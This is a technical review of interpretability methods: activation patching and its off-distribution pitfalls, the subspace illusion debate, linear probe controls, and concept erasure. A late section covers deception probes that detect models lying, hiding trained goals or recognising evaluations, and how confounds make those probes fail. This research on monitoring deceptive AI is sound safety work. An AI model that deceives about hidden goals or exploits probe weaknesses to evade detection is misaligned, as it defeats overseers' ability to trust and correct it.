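Grant and colleagues measured three common interventions in language models: adding the average difference between activations in two conditions, replacing an activation with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and a version of distributed alignment search (DAS). Their main measure was the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance that the points in one set must move to match another set. For all three methods, the altered activations were further from the natural ones than two natural samples were from each other. The activations therefore shifted as a group, but this measure doesn't show what share of individual interventions left the natural set. They also caution that a shift doesn't make a method's conclusions wrong.

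### Harmless and harmful departures

Some departures can't matter. If the next step multiplies the activation by a matrix $W$, and $v$ is a vector with $Wv = 0$, then

$$W(h+v) = Wh,$$

so adding $v$ changes nothing downstream. Such vectors make up the null space of $W$. A departure can also be harmless if later layers use only the sign of a quantity and the intervention changes only its size. Whether it is harmless depends on the claim, however. A change that leaves the final answer alone may still alter a layer in between, and would then mislead a researcher who was studying that layer.

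A harmful departure can activate what Grant and colleagues call a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs but affects the output after an intervention. In their example, a layer with four activations feeds three ReLU neurons, and the network outputs "class A" if any of these neurons is active. The third neuron computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4)$.

| Class | Natural activations | Third neuron |
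|---|---|---|
| A | $(1,0,1,0)$ and $(0,1,1,0)$ | 0 |
| B | $(0,0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1,1)$ | 0 |

The average difference between the classes is $(0.5, 0.5, 0, -0.5)$. Adding it to the first class-B activation gives $(0.5, 0.5, 1, -0.5)$. The third neuron now outputs 0.5, which makes the network answer A, but this neuron never fires for a real class-A input. A researcher would probably still conclude that the added vector carries what the network uses to recognise class A. Adding the same vector to the second class-B activation also produces the answer A, but through the first neuron, which some real class-A inputs do use.

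To confirm that the off-distribution part caused the change, they moved the altered activation to the nearest mixture of natural class-A activations, and the answer was no longer A. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a mixture of natural activations need not be natural itself. The nearest mixture here is $(0.5, 0.5, 1, 0)$, halfway between the two real class-A activations, and none of the three neurons fires there.

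An intervention can also have effects that appear only in some contexts, called dormant behavioural changes. In an extended version of the example, the network has a third possible answer, C, and receives a separate signal from the context. On natural inputs, it answers C only if that signal exceeds 1.25. After the intervention on the first class-B activation, a signal of 0.75 is enough. A researcher who tested the intervention only with weaker signals would see the expected answer, A, every time. Ruling out such changes would require testing every context, which isn't feasible.

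### Keeping interventions close to natural activations

The proposed remedy adds a penalty to the training of DAS. After a swap, the activation should encode a known combination of variables, such as "first name repeated, answer Mary". The researchers collect natural activations from inputs that really have this combination and average them. With $\hat h$ for the altered activation and $c$ for the average, the penalty is

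$$\tfrac12\lVert \hat h - c\rVert^2 - \tfrac12\cos(\hat h, c),$$

which is lowest when the two vectors coincide.

In a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small weight on this penalty brought the altered activations closer to the natural ones without lowering interchange intervention accuracy. Grant and colleagues also built an artificial task with ten classes, two meaningful dimensions and 16 dimensions of noise, and trained on it with only a version of the penalty, applied only to the meaningful dimensions. The earth mover's distance along those dimensions fell from 0.032 to 0.007, while accuracy stayed above 99%. The directions found this way also gave higher accuracy on classes outside the training set. Across 30 training runs, the distance explained 73% of the variation in accuracy on those classes.

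The method requires researchers to know which natural inputs share the right variables, so it can't test a variable that nobody has proposed. Its target is also an average, which may be off-distribution, like the midpoint in the three-neuron example. Activations closer to natural ones are less likely to activate hidden pathways, but they still can.

### The subspace patching illusion

Searching for a direction to patch is riskier than choosing one in advance, because the search may favour directions that activate a hidden pathway. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, described a way in which this can happen. To patch a direction $v$ of length 1 from input $A$ into input $B$, a researcher computes

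$$h_B' = h_B + (v\cdot h_A - v\cdot h_B)\,v.$$

The patch changes the answer only if the activations on the two inputs differ along $v$ and moving along $v$ affects the output. A direction the network uses has both properties. But a search can also produce a direction with both properties by combining one that has only the first with one that has only the second.

Their smallest example is a network that copies its input. It computes three activations, $h = (x, 0, x)$, and then the output $y = 2h_2 + h_3$. The first activation varies with the input but is disconnected from the output. The second is dormant: it would affect the output, but it is always 0. The third does the copying. Researchers can patch from input 5 into input 1 along $v = (1,1,0)/\sqrt2$, which combines the first two activations and leaves out the third.

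1. The activations are $(5,0,5)$ and $(1,0,1)$, so their readings along $v$ differ by $4/\sqrt2$.
2. The patch adds $4/\sqrt2$ times $v$, which is $(2,2,0)$.
3. The patched activation is $(3,2,1)$.
4. The output is $2\times2 + 1 = 5$, exactly as if the input had been 5.

The patch controls the output perfectly without changing the activation that carries the input. The variation in $h_1$ pushes $h_2$ to a value it never takes on its own.

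Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small. The IOI heads that steer the name movers away from the repeated name are in layers 7 and 8, and their output identifies that name mainly by its position. The MLP in layer 8 lies between these heads and the name movers, and earlier work had found that it contributes little. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find a direction for the position signal in this MLP's neurons and another in the residual stream just after it. Then they removed the part of each direction that the next relevant weights map to zero. The table shows how much the logit difference fell when they patched between sentences with the names in opposite orders.

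| What they patched | MLP in layer 8 | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Its readable part only | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

Patching one direction in the MLP had a large effect, but most of it depended on a part of the direction that cannot influence the output by itself. Patching the entire MLP slightly helped the right answer. In the residual stream, all three patches had similar effects, as we would expect if the network uses the direction. The tests used names and sentence patterns absent from the training data, so simple memorisation can't explain the result.

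They expect such directions to exist in any MLP that lies between two communicating components. As a control, they replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers, searched again, and found a direction with an even stronger effect.

### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). Natural activations usually vary in directions that later weights map to zero, so even a good direction may have a component that those weights remove. They think the patches reveal real facts about how the network arranges its representations.

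They applied the test to the third activation of the copying network, which everyone agrees does the copying. Its direction is $(0,0,1)$, part of which lies in the null space of the output weights. Removing that part leaves $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$, and patching with this vector gives 1.8 instead of 5, only 20% of the intended change. The test would therefore classify the correct direction as an illusion too.

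The 20% loss arises because the vector is shorter than 1. Wu and colleagues expect a larger loss with a vector of length 1, but the patched activation is then $(1, 1.6, 1.8)$ and the output is 5, so the correct direction passes. The illusory direction also passes, because only one direction in this network affects the output, and removing the unreadable part of either candidate leaves exactly that direction. The test therefore can't tell good directions from bad ones in the example used to introduce it. It could distinguish more directions in GPT-2, where the MLP writes to 768 dimensions.

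Wu and colleagues also object that the GPT-2 effect is too small. Patching the MLP direction changed the model's preferred name in only 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything. They note that lowering the right name's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 halves the logit difference without changing the answer. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components usually share a job, so one that supplies half the effect is important. Both groups obtained nearly the same accuracies, about 4% in the MLP and 70 to 75% in the residual stream, so a researcher who looked only at accuracy would have avoided the mistake in this case.

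Accuracy would not have helped with factual recall. In GPT-2 XL, Makelov and colleagues found directions that made the model give another landmark's city, but the effect disappeared when they kept only the readable part of each direction. Wu and colleagues object that each search used a single pair of facts, so it could succeed by finding any direction that produces the second answer. This is a serious flaw if the aim is to find where facts are stored. The later conference version, *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024), co-authored by Geiger, reports that the effect seems strongest when the search overfits a small dataset.

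The deeper disagreement is about which description of a network is right. In the copying network, patching along $(1,1,0)$ raises the output by 4 and patching along $(1,-1,0)$ lowers it by 4, so we could say that the network computes $x - x + x$, with two signals that always cancel. Makelov and colleagues accept that nothing in this toy network rules out that description. They think it unlikely that real MLPs contain many strong signals that cancel almost exactly, and the random-weight control supports them. A search that succeeds whatever the weights are gives little evidence about what training put in them. The reply doesn't address this control. Patching the whole MLP is therefore a better guide to what the MLP does on ordinary sentences than patching along the learned direction.

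### Comparing a part with the whole

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, turned that comparison into a general test. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the two activations, and let $w$ be the gradient of the output. For small changes, patching along a direction $d$ has the effect

$$e(d) = (w\cdot d)(d\cdot\Delta).$$

Over a full set of perpendicular directions, these effects add up to $w\cdot\Delta$, the effect of patching the whole activation. One direction can have a larger effect than the whole only if the other effects add up to a negative number. A two-dimensional example of the subspace illusion has $\Delta = (1,0)$ and $w = (0,1)$. The inputs differ only in a coordinate that the output doesn't use, so patching the whole activation does nothing. But patching along the direction halfway between $\Delta$ and $w$ has an effect of ½, and patching along the perpendicular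 direction has an effect of −½.

Tanyel and Ayvaz compared distributed alignment search (DAS) with patching the whole residual stream at 18,221 combinations of layer and word position in six small models. DAS had a significantly larger effect at 16,489 of them. At 4,300, DAS changed the output although whole-state patching had no significant positive effect, even when they also patched a second position. Most of these effects were small, with a median of 4% of the effect of replacing the entire input. Holding later attention patterns at their original values removed about three-quarters of their total. A learned direction can make later heads attend to a position that they would otherwise mostly ignore.

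Much of the excess came from the training objective, which in DAS normally scores larger effects higher. When the researchers instead trained it to match the effect of whole-state patching, the excess almost vanished. But matching the size of an effect doesn't show that the same pathway produces it. In the copying network, the illusory direction and the whole activation both raise the output by exactly 4. Conversely, the residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues consider genuine has a larger effect than the whole activation, at 140.7% against 123.6%.

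### Checks and their blind spots

The most direct check is to compare altered activations with natural ones. A researcher can measure the distance to the nearest natural activation, estimate how common such activations are, or calculate the dose for one component on a pair of prompts. Checking neurons one at a time is not enough, because $p = 2$ and $q = 3$ in the first example would both pass. Checking whole vectors is better, but a large difference may lie in the null space, and a small one may cross a threshold. It also helps to look for neurons that fire only after the intervention. This would catch $r$, but not a neuron that also fires naturally and is now responding to an unfamiliar combination, as in the second class-B case.

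Researchers may also require the altered network to produce coherent output. If a language model produces gibberish, the intervention has probably caused general damage. Fluent output is much weaker evidence that the network is in a state it would reach by itself, because the subspace illusion produces the answer the researcher hoped for, and a dormant change produces normal answers until the context changes.

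Size-matched random controls test whether any disturbance of the same size would have had the same effect. The researcher adds a random vector of the same length as the change under study and compares the results. In a large activation space, however, a random direction barely overlaps with the few directions to which the output is sensitive. A direction found by optimisation will therefore usually have a larger effect, whether or not the network uses it. Repeating the whole search in a network with random weights is a fairer control for a learned direction. But as Tanyel and Ayvaz point out, this tests the network as a whole and doesn't establish what the trained network does at one particular place.

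Even replacement values that occur on real inputs can be inconsistent with the activations around them. Patching every position in a layer at once with activations from another input avoids this, provided that the two inputs have the same length and later layers take no input from before the patched layer. The rest of the network then runs exactly as it would on the other input, so the patch can't show which part of the layer matters. Patching a smaller part can locate the effect more precisely, but it leaves more of the original activations in place, and the new values may conflict with them.

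## How probes are trained and what a good score shows

A probe only reads activations recorded during ordinary runs, so it can't push the network into an unnatural state as an ablation or a patch can. But a high score is hard to interpret. The probe may have learned to do the task itself, or it may be detecting another property that usually accompanies the labeled one.

### Training a linear probe

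Suppose we want to know whether a language model's activations carry the information that the subject of a sentence is plural.

1. Collect sentences and label each one 1 (plural) or 0 (singular).
2. Run the model on every sentence and save the activation vector $h$ from one place, such as the residual stream after layer 10 at the last word. The model's own weights stay fixed.
3. Set some of the data aside for testing. Near-copies, such as successive states from one sequence, should stay on the same side of the split, or the probe can score well by recognising them.
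4. Fit a weight vector $w$ and a number $b$ so that
$$p = \sigma(w\cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$
is close to 1 for plural subjects and close to 0 for singular ones. Training minimises the average of $-\log p$ on the first group and $-\log(1-p)$ on the second, often with a penalty on large weights.
5. Measure accuracy or ROC-AUC on the test data.
6. Repeat at other layers and compare the scores.

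In the earlier network with $n_1 = A+B$ and $n_2 = A-B$, a probe for "A is positive" could use $w = (1,1)$ and $b = 0$. Then $w\cdot h = 2A$, so $w$ is the direction that carries $A$, and $p$ is 0.88 when $A$ is 1 and 0.12 when $A$ is −1, whatever $B$ is.

In a recurrent network, a researcher can also train a separate probe for each time step or one probe for all of them. If the separate probes succeed and the shared one fails, the hidden state carries the information at every step, but in a direction that changes between steps. The first step at which a probe succeeds shows when the information becomes readable. This matters for a network that may need several steps to plan its moves in Sokoban.

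In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) compared probes to thermometers placed throughout a network. They trained a probe after each block of a 50-layer image classifier to predict what the image showed. The probes' error fell almost steadily, from 99% on the raw pixels to 94% after the first block and 31% after the last. Each layer only transforms what it receives, so it can't add information about the image. The later layers put the information into a form that a linear classifier can use.

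Probe accuracy can also improve from layer to layer in an untrained network. In a small network for classifying handwritten digits, Alain and Bengio found that probe error fell from 8% to 2% across layers whose weights were still random. Before crediting training for a probe's success, researchers therefore need to run the same probe on an untrained network and on the raw input.

### How much the probe learns by itself

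A flexible enough probe can learn almost any task if its input identifies the example. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this ability by giving probes a task that no network could have learned. Their real task was to label each word with one of 45 parts of speech, using activations from ELMo, a recurrent language model. For the control task, they picked a random label for each word in the vocabulary and used it wherever the word appeared. If "dog" drew the label for a verb, every "dog" was a verb. A probe can solve this task only by memorising the label of each word. They defined

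$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

| Probe on ELMo's first recurrent layer | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 neurons | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 neurons | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large probe's extra 0.1 points may come from its greater capacity rather than from anything in ELMo. Even the linear probe memorised many of the random labels. Dropout, the usual way to regularise a probe, didn't reliably improve selectivity, but shrinking the hidden layer did.

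Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. Linear probes reached 97.2% accuracy on ELMo's first recurrent layer, 96.6% on its second, and 96.3% on a version with untrained recurrent layers. But the second layer had the highest selectivity, at 31.4, compared with 26.0 for the first layer and 20.6 for the untrained version. Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes on the first layer and the untrained version rely more on recognising individual words, which is often enough to predict the part of speech.

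The control has to match the shortcut the researcher is worried about. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict whether patching in a state from a model's written reasoning will recover the right answer. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by reading only the position. One control therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. The real probes beat this control in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.284 ROC-AUC in one model and 0.263 in another. Probes on a recurrent network need the same precaution if the probed property becomes more or less common over time. For probes that predict numbers, the score in *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) is one minus the ratio of the real error to the error on shuffled targets.

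Low selectivity doesn't always mean a bad probe, because the control score depends on the representation as well as the probe. A random label attached to a word is easy to predict from any representation that identifies the word clearly. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that scored 74.48% on random part-of-speech labels. It had the worst selectivity of the methods compared, but another test in the same paper favored it.

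### Measuring the effort as well as the accuracy

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, replaced accuracy with the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. In the version that is easier to run, the sender divides the labels into blocks. The first block goes without any help from a probe. Sender and receiver then train identical probes on the labels sent so far, use them to compress the next block, and repeat. With $K$ possible labels, $t_1$ labels in the first block and $S$ blocks, the total is

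$$L = t_1\log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1}\log_2 p_i(\text{labels in block } i+1),$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that a probe trained on the first $i$ blocks gives to the correct labels.

Suppose there are 12 yes/no labels in three blocks of four. The first block takes 4 bits to encode. With one representation, the probe trained on that block gives every correct label a probability of 0.9, so each remaining label takes 0.15 bits and the total is 5.2. With a second representation, the probe still gives each label a probability of 0.5 after four examples and reaches 0.9 only after eight, so the total is 8.6. Both probes end with the same accuracy, but the property is harder to learn from the second representation.

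On ELMo's word vectors, before any recurrent layer, Voita and Titov's probe scored higher on the random labels (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%). But the description length, the amount of data needed to send the labels, was 302 kilobits for the random labels and 173 for the real ones. On the first recurrent layer, it was 515 kilobits for the random labels and 96 for the real ones. Across ten probe designs on the word vectors, description length was always shorter for the real labels, but accuracy was higher for them in only two.

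A second version of the measure penalizes the size of the probe and removes neurons that don't help enough to outweigh the penalty. The hidden layers started with 1,000 neurons each. After training, they had 33 to 75 left for real labels and 137 to 481 for random ones.

Sparse probes are more restricted and read only a few of the network's neurons. If a sparse probe succeeds, this shows that the information is concentrated in those neurons. If it fails, the information may be absent, or it may be spread across more neurons than the probe reads and easy to recover from the full set. In the two-neuron example, a probe restricted to $n_1$ would receive only $A+B$ and often predict $A$ incorrectly.

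### The objection that the information was there all along

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue that probing cannot measure how much a network has learned about a property if "how much" means information in the technical sense. Let $T$ be the property, $S$ the sentence and $R$ the network's representation of the sentence. The mutual information $I(T;R)$ is the reduction in uncertainty about $T$ from knowing $R$. Processing cannot create information, so $I(T;R) \le I(T;S)$. If no two sentences produce the same representation, which is nearly certain with vectors of real numbers, the sentence can be worked out from $R$, so the reverse inequality holds too. Therefore

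$$I(T;R) = I(T;S).$$

The network's representation contains exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does, however well or badly training went.

Pimentel and colleagues also reject the preference for simple probes. With $H(T)$ for the uncertainty about $T$ and $H_q(T\mid R)$ for the average number of bits that probe $q$ needs per label,

$$I(T;R) \ge H(T) - H_q(T\mid R).$$

Every probe gives a lower bound on the information in a representation, so the probe that performs best gives the closest estimate, whatever its size. Some researchers also see no reason to penalise memorisation, since people have to memorise words to know a language.

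The baseline was fastText, which gives a word the same vector in every sentence. It was compared with BERT, a transformer whose vectors depend on the sentence. For English, uncertainty about a word's part of speech fell from 3.61 bits to 0.39 with fastText and 0.23 with BERT. BERT did better than fastText on parts of speech in only five of eleven languages. It always did better on grammatical relations between words, but by at most 12% of the original uncertainty. Much of what probes had found in BERT was therefore available from the words alone.

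In Turkish, fastText left 0.23 bits of uncertainty about parts of speech and BERT left 0.36. Pimentel and colleagues attribute the gap to the difficulty of learning to extract the word from BERT's vector with limited data. The BERT vector can't contain less information than the fastText vector, because it also determines the word.

The argument does not apply to how easily information can be extracted, as Pimentel and colleagues accept. In Alain and Bengio's example, the raw digits of an image file contain more information than the picture of a lion they encode, but only the picture helps someone facing the lion. Linear probes measure one kind of ease that matters inside a network, since a neuron in the next layer also starts with a weighted sum of its inputs. Description length measures another kind of ease. A reply, *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020),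 narrows the remaining dispute by showing that randomising the labels and randomising the representations are equivalent controls.

### Labels that vary with something else

A probe can pass all these checks and still detect the wrong property. Suppose we train a probe to tell whether a prompt is a test of the model or a request from a real user. If most tests in our data are multiple-choice questions and most real requests are not, the probe can score well by detecting the multiple-choice format.

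| | Multiple choice | Free text |
|---|---|---|
| **Confounded set:** test | 450 | 50 |
| **Confounded set:** real request | 50 | 450 |
| **Balanced set:** test | 250 | 250 |
| **Balanced set:** real request | 250 | 250 |

A probe that detects only multiple-choice format calls every multiple-choice prompt a test and everything else a real request. On the confounded set, it correctly classifies 450 tests and 450 requests, for 90% accuracy. On the balanced set, it correctly classifies 250 of each, for 50% accuracy, which is chance level. It would score 90% again on new test data from the confounded source. Selectivity would be high and the description length short, because the format is easy to read from the activations. On confounded data, the problem appears only when we score each combination of format and label separately, since the probe gets all 100 unusual prompts wrong.

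Devbunova ran almost exactly this experiment on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026). Earlier studies had used probes to argue that language models can tell when someone is testing them. Devbunova trained one probe in the usual way, on benchmark questions and ordinary user requests of matching length, and another on all four combinations of purpose and format.

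| Prompts | Usual probe: classed as tests | Four-way probe: classed as tests |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Conversational test prompts | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| User requests | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| User requests rewritten as benchmark questions | 94.5% | 7.2% |

If we weight the four groups equally, the usual probe is right 51% of the time and the four-way probe 98%. Rewriting requests in a formal academic tone without changing their structure had almost no effect, so the usual probe was responding to layout, not style. The four-way probe's success is harder to interpret because the conversational "tests" were opening lines from a dialogue dataset and all the user requests came from one other collection, which the probe may have learned to recognise.

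If two properties always occur together in the data, even a careful analysis cannot separate them. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, trained probes on Qwen3-14B to distinguish deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning (inference to the best explanation). The probes reached 100% accuracy at layer 32, but each kind of reasoning came from its own benchmark, so a probe that detected only the benchmark would also have scored 100%. The researchers used regression to remove the parts of the activations that could be predicted from the benchmark's identity, the number of answer options and the response length. Accuracy fell to 33.5%, where chance is 33.3%.

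They conclude that the separation came entirely from format, but the test could hardly have ended differently. Each benchmark corresponds to exactly one label, so removing benchmark identity makes the three groups' averages nearly equal and also removes any linear signal about reasoning. They acknowledge that the method may remove genuine signal. They also report an accuracy of 33.3% from the number of options alone, which is odd because that number identifies every abductive question and should allow 66.7%. The experiment shows that the original 100% is not evidence of separate reasoning modes, but it doesn't show that such modes are absent. Settling that would require testing different kinds of reasoning in the same format.

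### Probes for truth and deception

Researchers hope to use probes to catch language models that lie, and this work has exposed many confounds. Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, trained probes on simple examples, such as role-play in which a character has a reason to deceive, and tested them in more realistic settings. Apollo Research, which published the probes, reported some errors that were hard to explain, including a high deception score for an honest reply. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) found that probes on Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters had a ROC-AUC above 0.96 on clean benchmarks but performed far worse on changed data.

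von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, looked for the reasons. They had Llama 3.3 70B and two other models answer factual questions both as ordinary assistants and as characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. At first the true answers followed the assistant's instructions and the false ones followed the character's, so a probe could succeed by reading the instructions. They then placed both answers after the character's instructions. A further test set compliance against truth. The model had to give 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the probe had to rank "(13)" as more truthful than "[11]".

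The table gives the ROC-AUC on Llama for five of the probes. A score of 0 means that the probe ranked every pair backwards.

| Training data | Separate instructions | Same instructions | Truth against compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play with a motive to deceive | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| 129,776 honest and dishonest replies | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
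| True and false statements of simple facts | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Simple facts, plus orders to answer falsely | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

Seven of the eight earlier probes scored below chance on the compliance test. The eighth scored 0.956 there but 0.000 on a test involving a character's private beliefs. The probe with by far the most training data also failed. Von Klinski and colleagues trained their own probe, the last in the table, on examples in which the model was told to give the wrong answer, so that truth no longer correlated with obedience or with the likelier reply. Its perfect compliance score is unsurprising, since they designed the training data for that purpose, but its 0.976 on the private-beliefs test is better evidence. All these probes were linear, so at least some of the earlier failures came from the training data rather than the limits of a linear readout.

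Their results depend on how they define a lie. When a flat-earther character says the Earth is flat, that counts as a lie because the ordinary assistant would deny it, so a probe that tracked the character's beliefs would score poorly even if it worked correctly. Other confounds probably remain. In Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on all three tests for known confounds but scored 0.171 on the characters.

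A score below chance doesn't show that the model has stopped representing the truth. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) points out that when a model follows honest instructions, the true answer is also the prescribed answer, so a probe may learn either. When the model is instructed to lie, the prescribed answer is false, and a probe that learned to detect prescribed answers labels false answers as true. The paper recommends training probes on both honest and deceptive contexts. An earlier study found that probes trained only on affirmative statements similarly mixed truth with wording, and that adding negated statements separated the two.

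*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) reports the most impressive success. The researchers assembled 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources, with equal numbers of honest and dishonest examples, and controlled for length and number of messages. They also mixed text from the model with text from elsewhere, so that the probe couldn't use authorship as a clue. Then they tested the probe on two models, only one of which had been trained to pursue a particular hidden goal. Both models denied having the goal in structurally identical transcripts, so no reader could tell from the text which one was lying. The probe separated the lies from the honest denials with a ROC-AUC of 0.995.

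With two models, a probe could be responding to some unrelated difference between them. But probes also separated a model's real hidden goal from other goals, with a ROC-AUC of up to 0.997, in a setting where an earlier study had found probes ineffective. They also detected false statements that widely used models made about politically sensitive topics when under pressure to lie. Most of the training data is still artificial, and only 5.5% of it includes written reasoning. The probe in the two-model test is a small transformer that combines activations from six layers and many tokens. This design suits a lie detector but makes the probe a poor guide to which component carries the information.

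## Information that is present but not used

Even when a probe detects exactly the intended property, the network may not use that information to produce its output. In the copying network from the subspace patching example, a probe can read the input perfectly from the first activation, but no later weight connects that activation to the output. In a larger network, unused information may be left over from an earlier layer or time step. It may also reach the output but be outweighed by a stronger signal for another answer.

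### When a probe beats the model's own answer

A language model can give a wrong answer even when a probe can read the right one from its activations. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (Karim, Sheaib and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-3B on prompts that assign one word to a first key and another word to a second key, with filler text after each, and then ask for the first word. With 256 tokens of filler after each assignment, the model was right 20% of the time. In 64% of its errors, it named another word from a list of about 50 candidates. On those errors, a linear probe on the final layer recovered the right word 73.9% of the time. With 512 tokens of filler, the probe's accuracy fell to 39.0%. On a harder task, which asked for the first of three words assigned to the same key, the probe's accuracy was 35.4% at the shorter distance and 12.4% at the longer one.

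Karim and colleagues compare these figures with a chance level of about 2%, or one in 50. But a probe that detected only which two words the prompt had assigned could be right about half the time, so 73.9% is less impressive than the comparison with 2% suggests. The researchers conclude that the final state contains the answer but the model fails to use it. They also argue that if a probe's output carries more information about the right answer than the model's own answer does, the model must be leaving some information unused. This is true, but it doesn't show where the information was lost.

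*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) gives a counterexample to the stronger reading, that the scores lack the information. In it, the right answer $Z$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, the final state $R$ equals $Z$, and the scores for the two answers are $S = (0, Z-2)$.

| $Z$ | Final state | Score for 0 | Score for 1 | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
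| 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

The model always answers 0. A probe on the final state recovers $Z$ every time, even when the model's answer is wrong. $Z$ can also be read exactly from the second score, so the information is still there after the scores are computed and is lost only when the model picks the higher one.

The general rule is the data-processing inequality, the principle that Pimentel and colleagues also relied on: processing cannot create information. The model computes the scores from the state, and its answer $\hat Z$ from the scores, so the mutual information with $Z$ can only shrink or stay the same along the way:

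$$I(Z;R) \ge I(Z;S) \ge I(Z;\hat Z).$$

In the example, the three values are 1, 1 and 0 bits. A probe that is more accurate than the model's answer suggests a gap between the first and third terms, but the whole gap may lie between the second and third. Looking only at errors makes the comparison even less informative, because when there are two possible answers, a rule that reverses the model's answer is right on every error.

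To test whether information is lost between the state and the scores, a researcher has to train one decoder on each and compare them. Ravulapalli and Chadha did this for Pythia-1.4B, using prompts that assigned a task to each of six entities. On 193 errors by the fully trained model, the state decoder was right 14.0% of the time and the score decoder 18.1%, so the state had no detectable advantage. But random guessing would be right 16.7% of the time, so neither decoder had learned much from its 20 training examples per task, and the test was too weak to rule out a loss.

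### Erasing a property and measuring the damage

A more direct way to test whether a network uses decodable information is to remove that information. In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues did this to find out which grammatical properties the language model BERT uses to predict words.

1. Train a linear probe for the property on the activations from one layer.
2. Remove the direction that the probe reads from every activation. A property with many labels has one direction per label.
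3. Train a new probe on the altered activations. If it still does better than always guessing the commonest label, remove its directions too, and repeat. This loop is called iterative nullspace projection.
4. Run the rest of the network from the altered activations and measure how well it predicts words.
5. Remove the same number of random directions instead, and compare the damage.
6. Supply the correct labels as extra input and retrain the final layer. If accuracy recovers, the loss of the property can account for the damage.

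The intact model predicted about 94% of words correctly, since in this version it could see the words it had to predict.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Commonest label | Directions removed | Word accuracy after erasure | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 11.4% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5% | 13.2% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3% | 31.8% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
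| Type of name | 93.5% | 86.1% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes could often detect where phrases start and end, but erasing this information did not hurt BERT's predictions. Across the six properties, probe accuracy barely correlated with the effect of erasure. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers. When they hid the words to be predicted, as in BERT's training, erasing information about where phrases start lowered accuracy slightly, from 57.7% to 56.9%.

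The first row is much less informative. The procedure removed 738 directions from BERT's 768-dimensional activations. Removing random directions on that scale did nearly as much damage, so most of the damage can't be attributed to the loss of information about grammatical relations.

### Erasing too much

*LEACE* (2023) introduced a more precise method, based on a theorem about when erasure is complete. No linear probe can do better than a constant guess on the usual training losses if and only if the average activation is the same for every label. To prove one direction, note that these losses are convex, so a linear probe's average loss over the activations for one label is at least its loss on their average. If every label has the same average activation, the probe can therefore do no better than a constant guess.

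It is therefore enough to make the averages equal. For a property with two labels, let $\delta$ be the difference between the two group averages, $\mu$ the overall average and $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix, which describes how the activations vary together. When $\Sigma$ is invertible, the LEACE formula reduces to

$$h' = h - \frac{\delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)}{\delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\delta}\;\delta.$$

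LEACE equalises the average activations across a property's values, and it changes the activations less than any other linear adjustment that does so. For a property with two values, it removes only one dimension. For 18 parts of speech in BERT, it removed 17 dimensions, while 20 rounds of iterative projection removed 360 and still left some of the property readable.

*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated three of the BERT experiments with both methods. The table gives word-prediction accuracy, which was 94.1% before any erasure.

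| Intervention | Grammatical relation | Part of speech, fine | Part of speech, coarse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative projection | 8.7% | 14.6% | 73.0% |
| As many random directions | 4.7% | 4.9% | 90.2% |
| LEACE | 86.8% | 71.0% | 90.2% |
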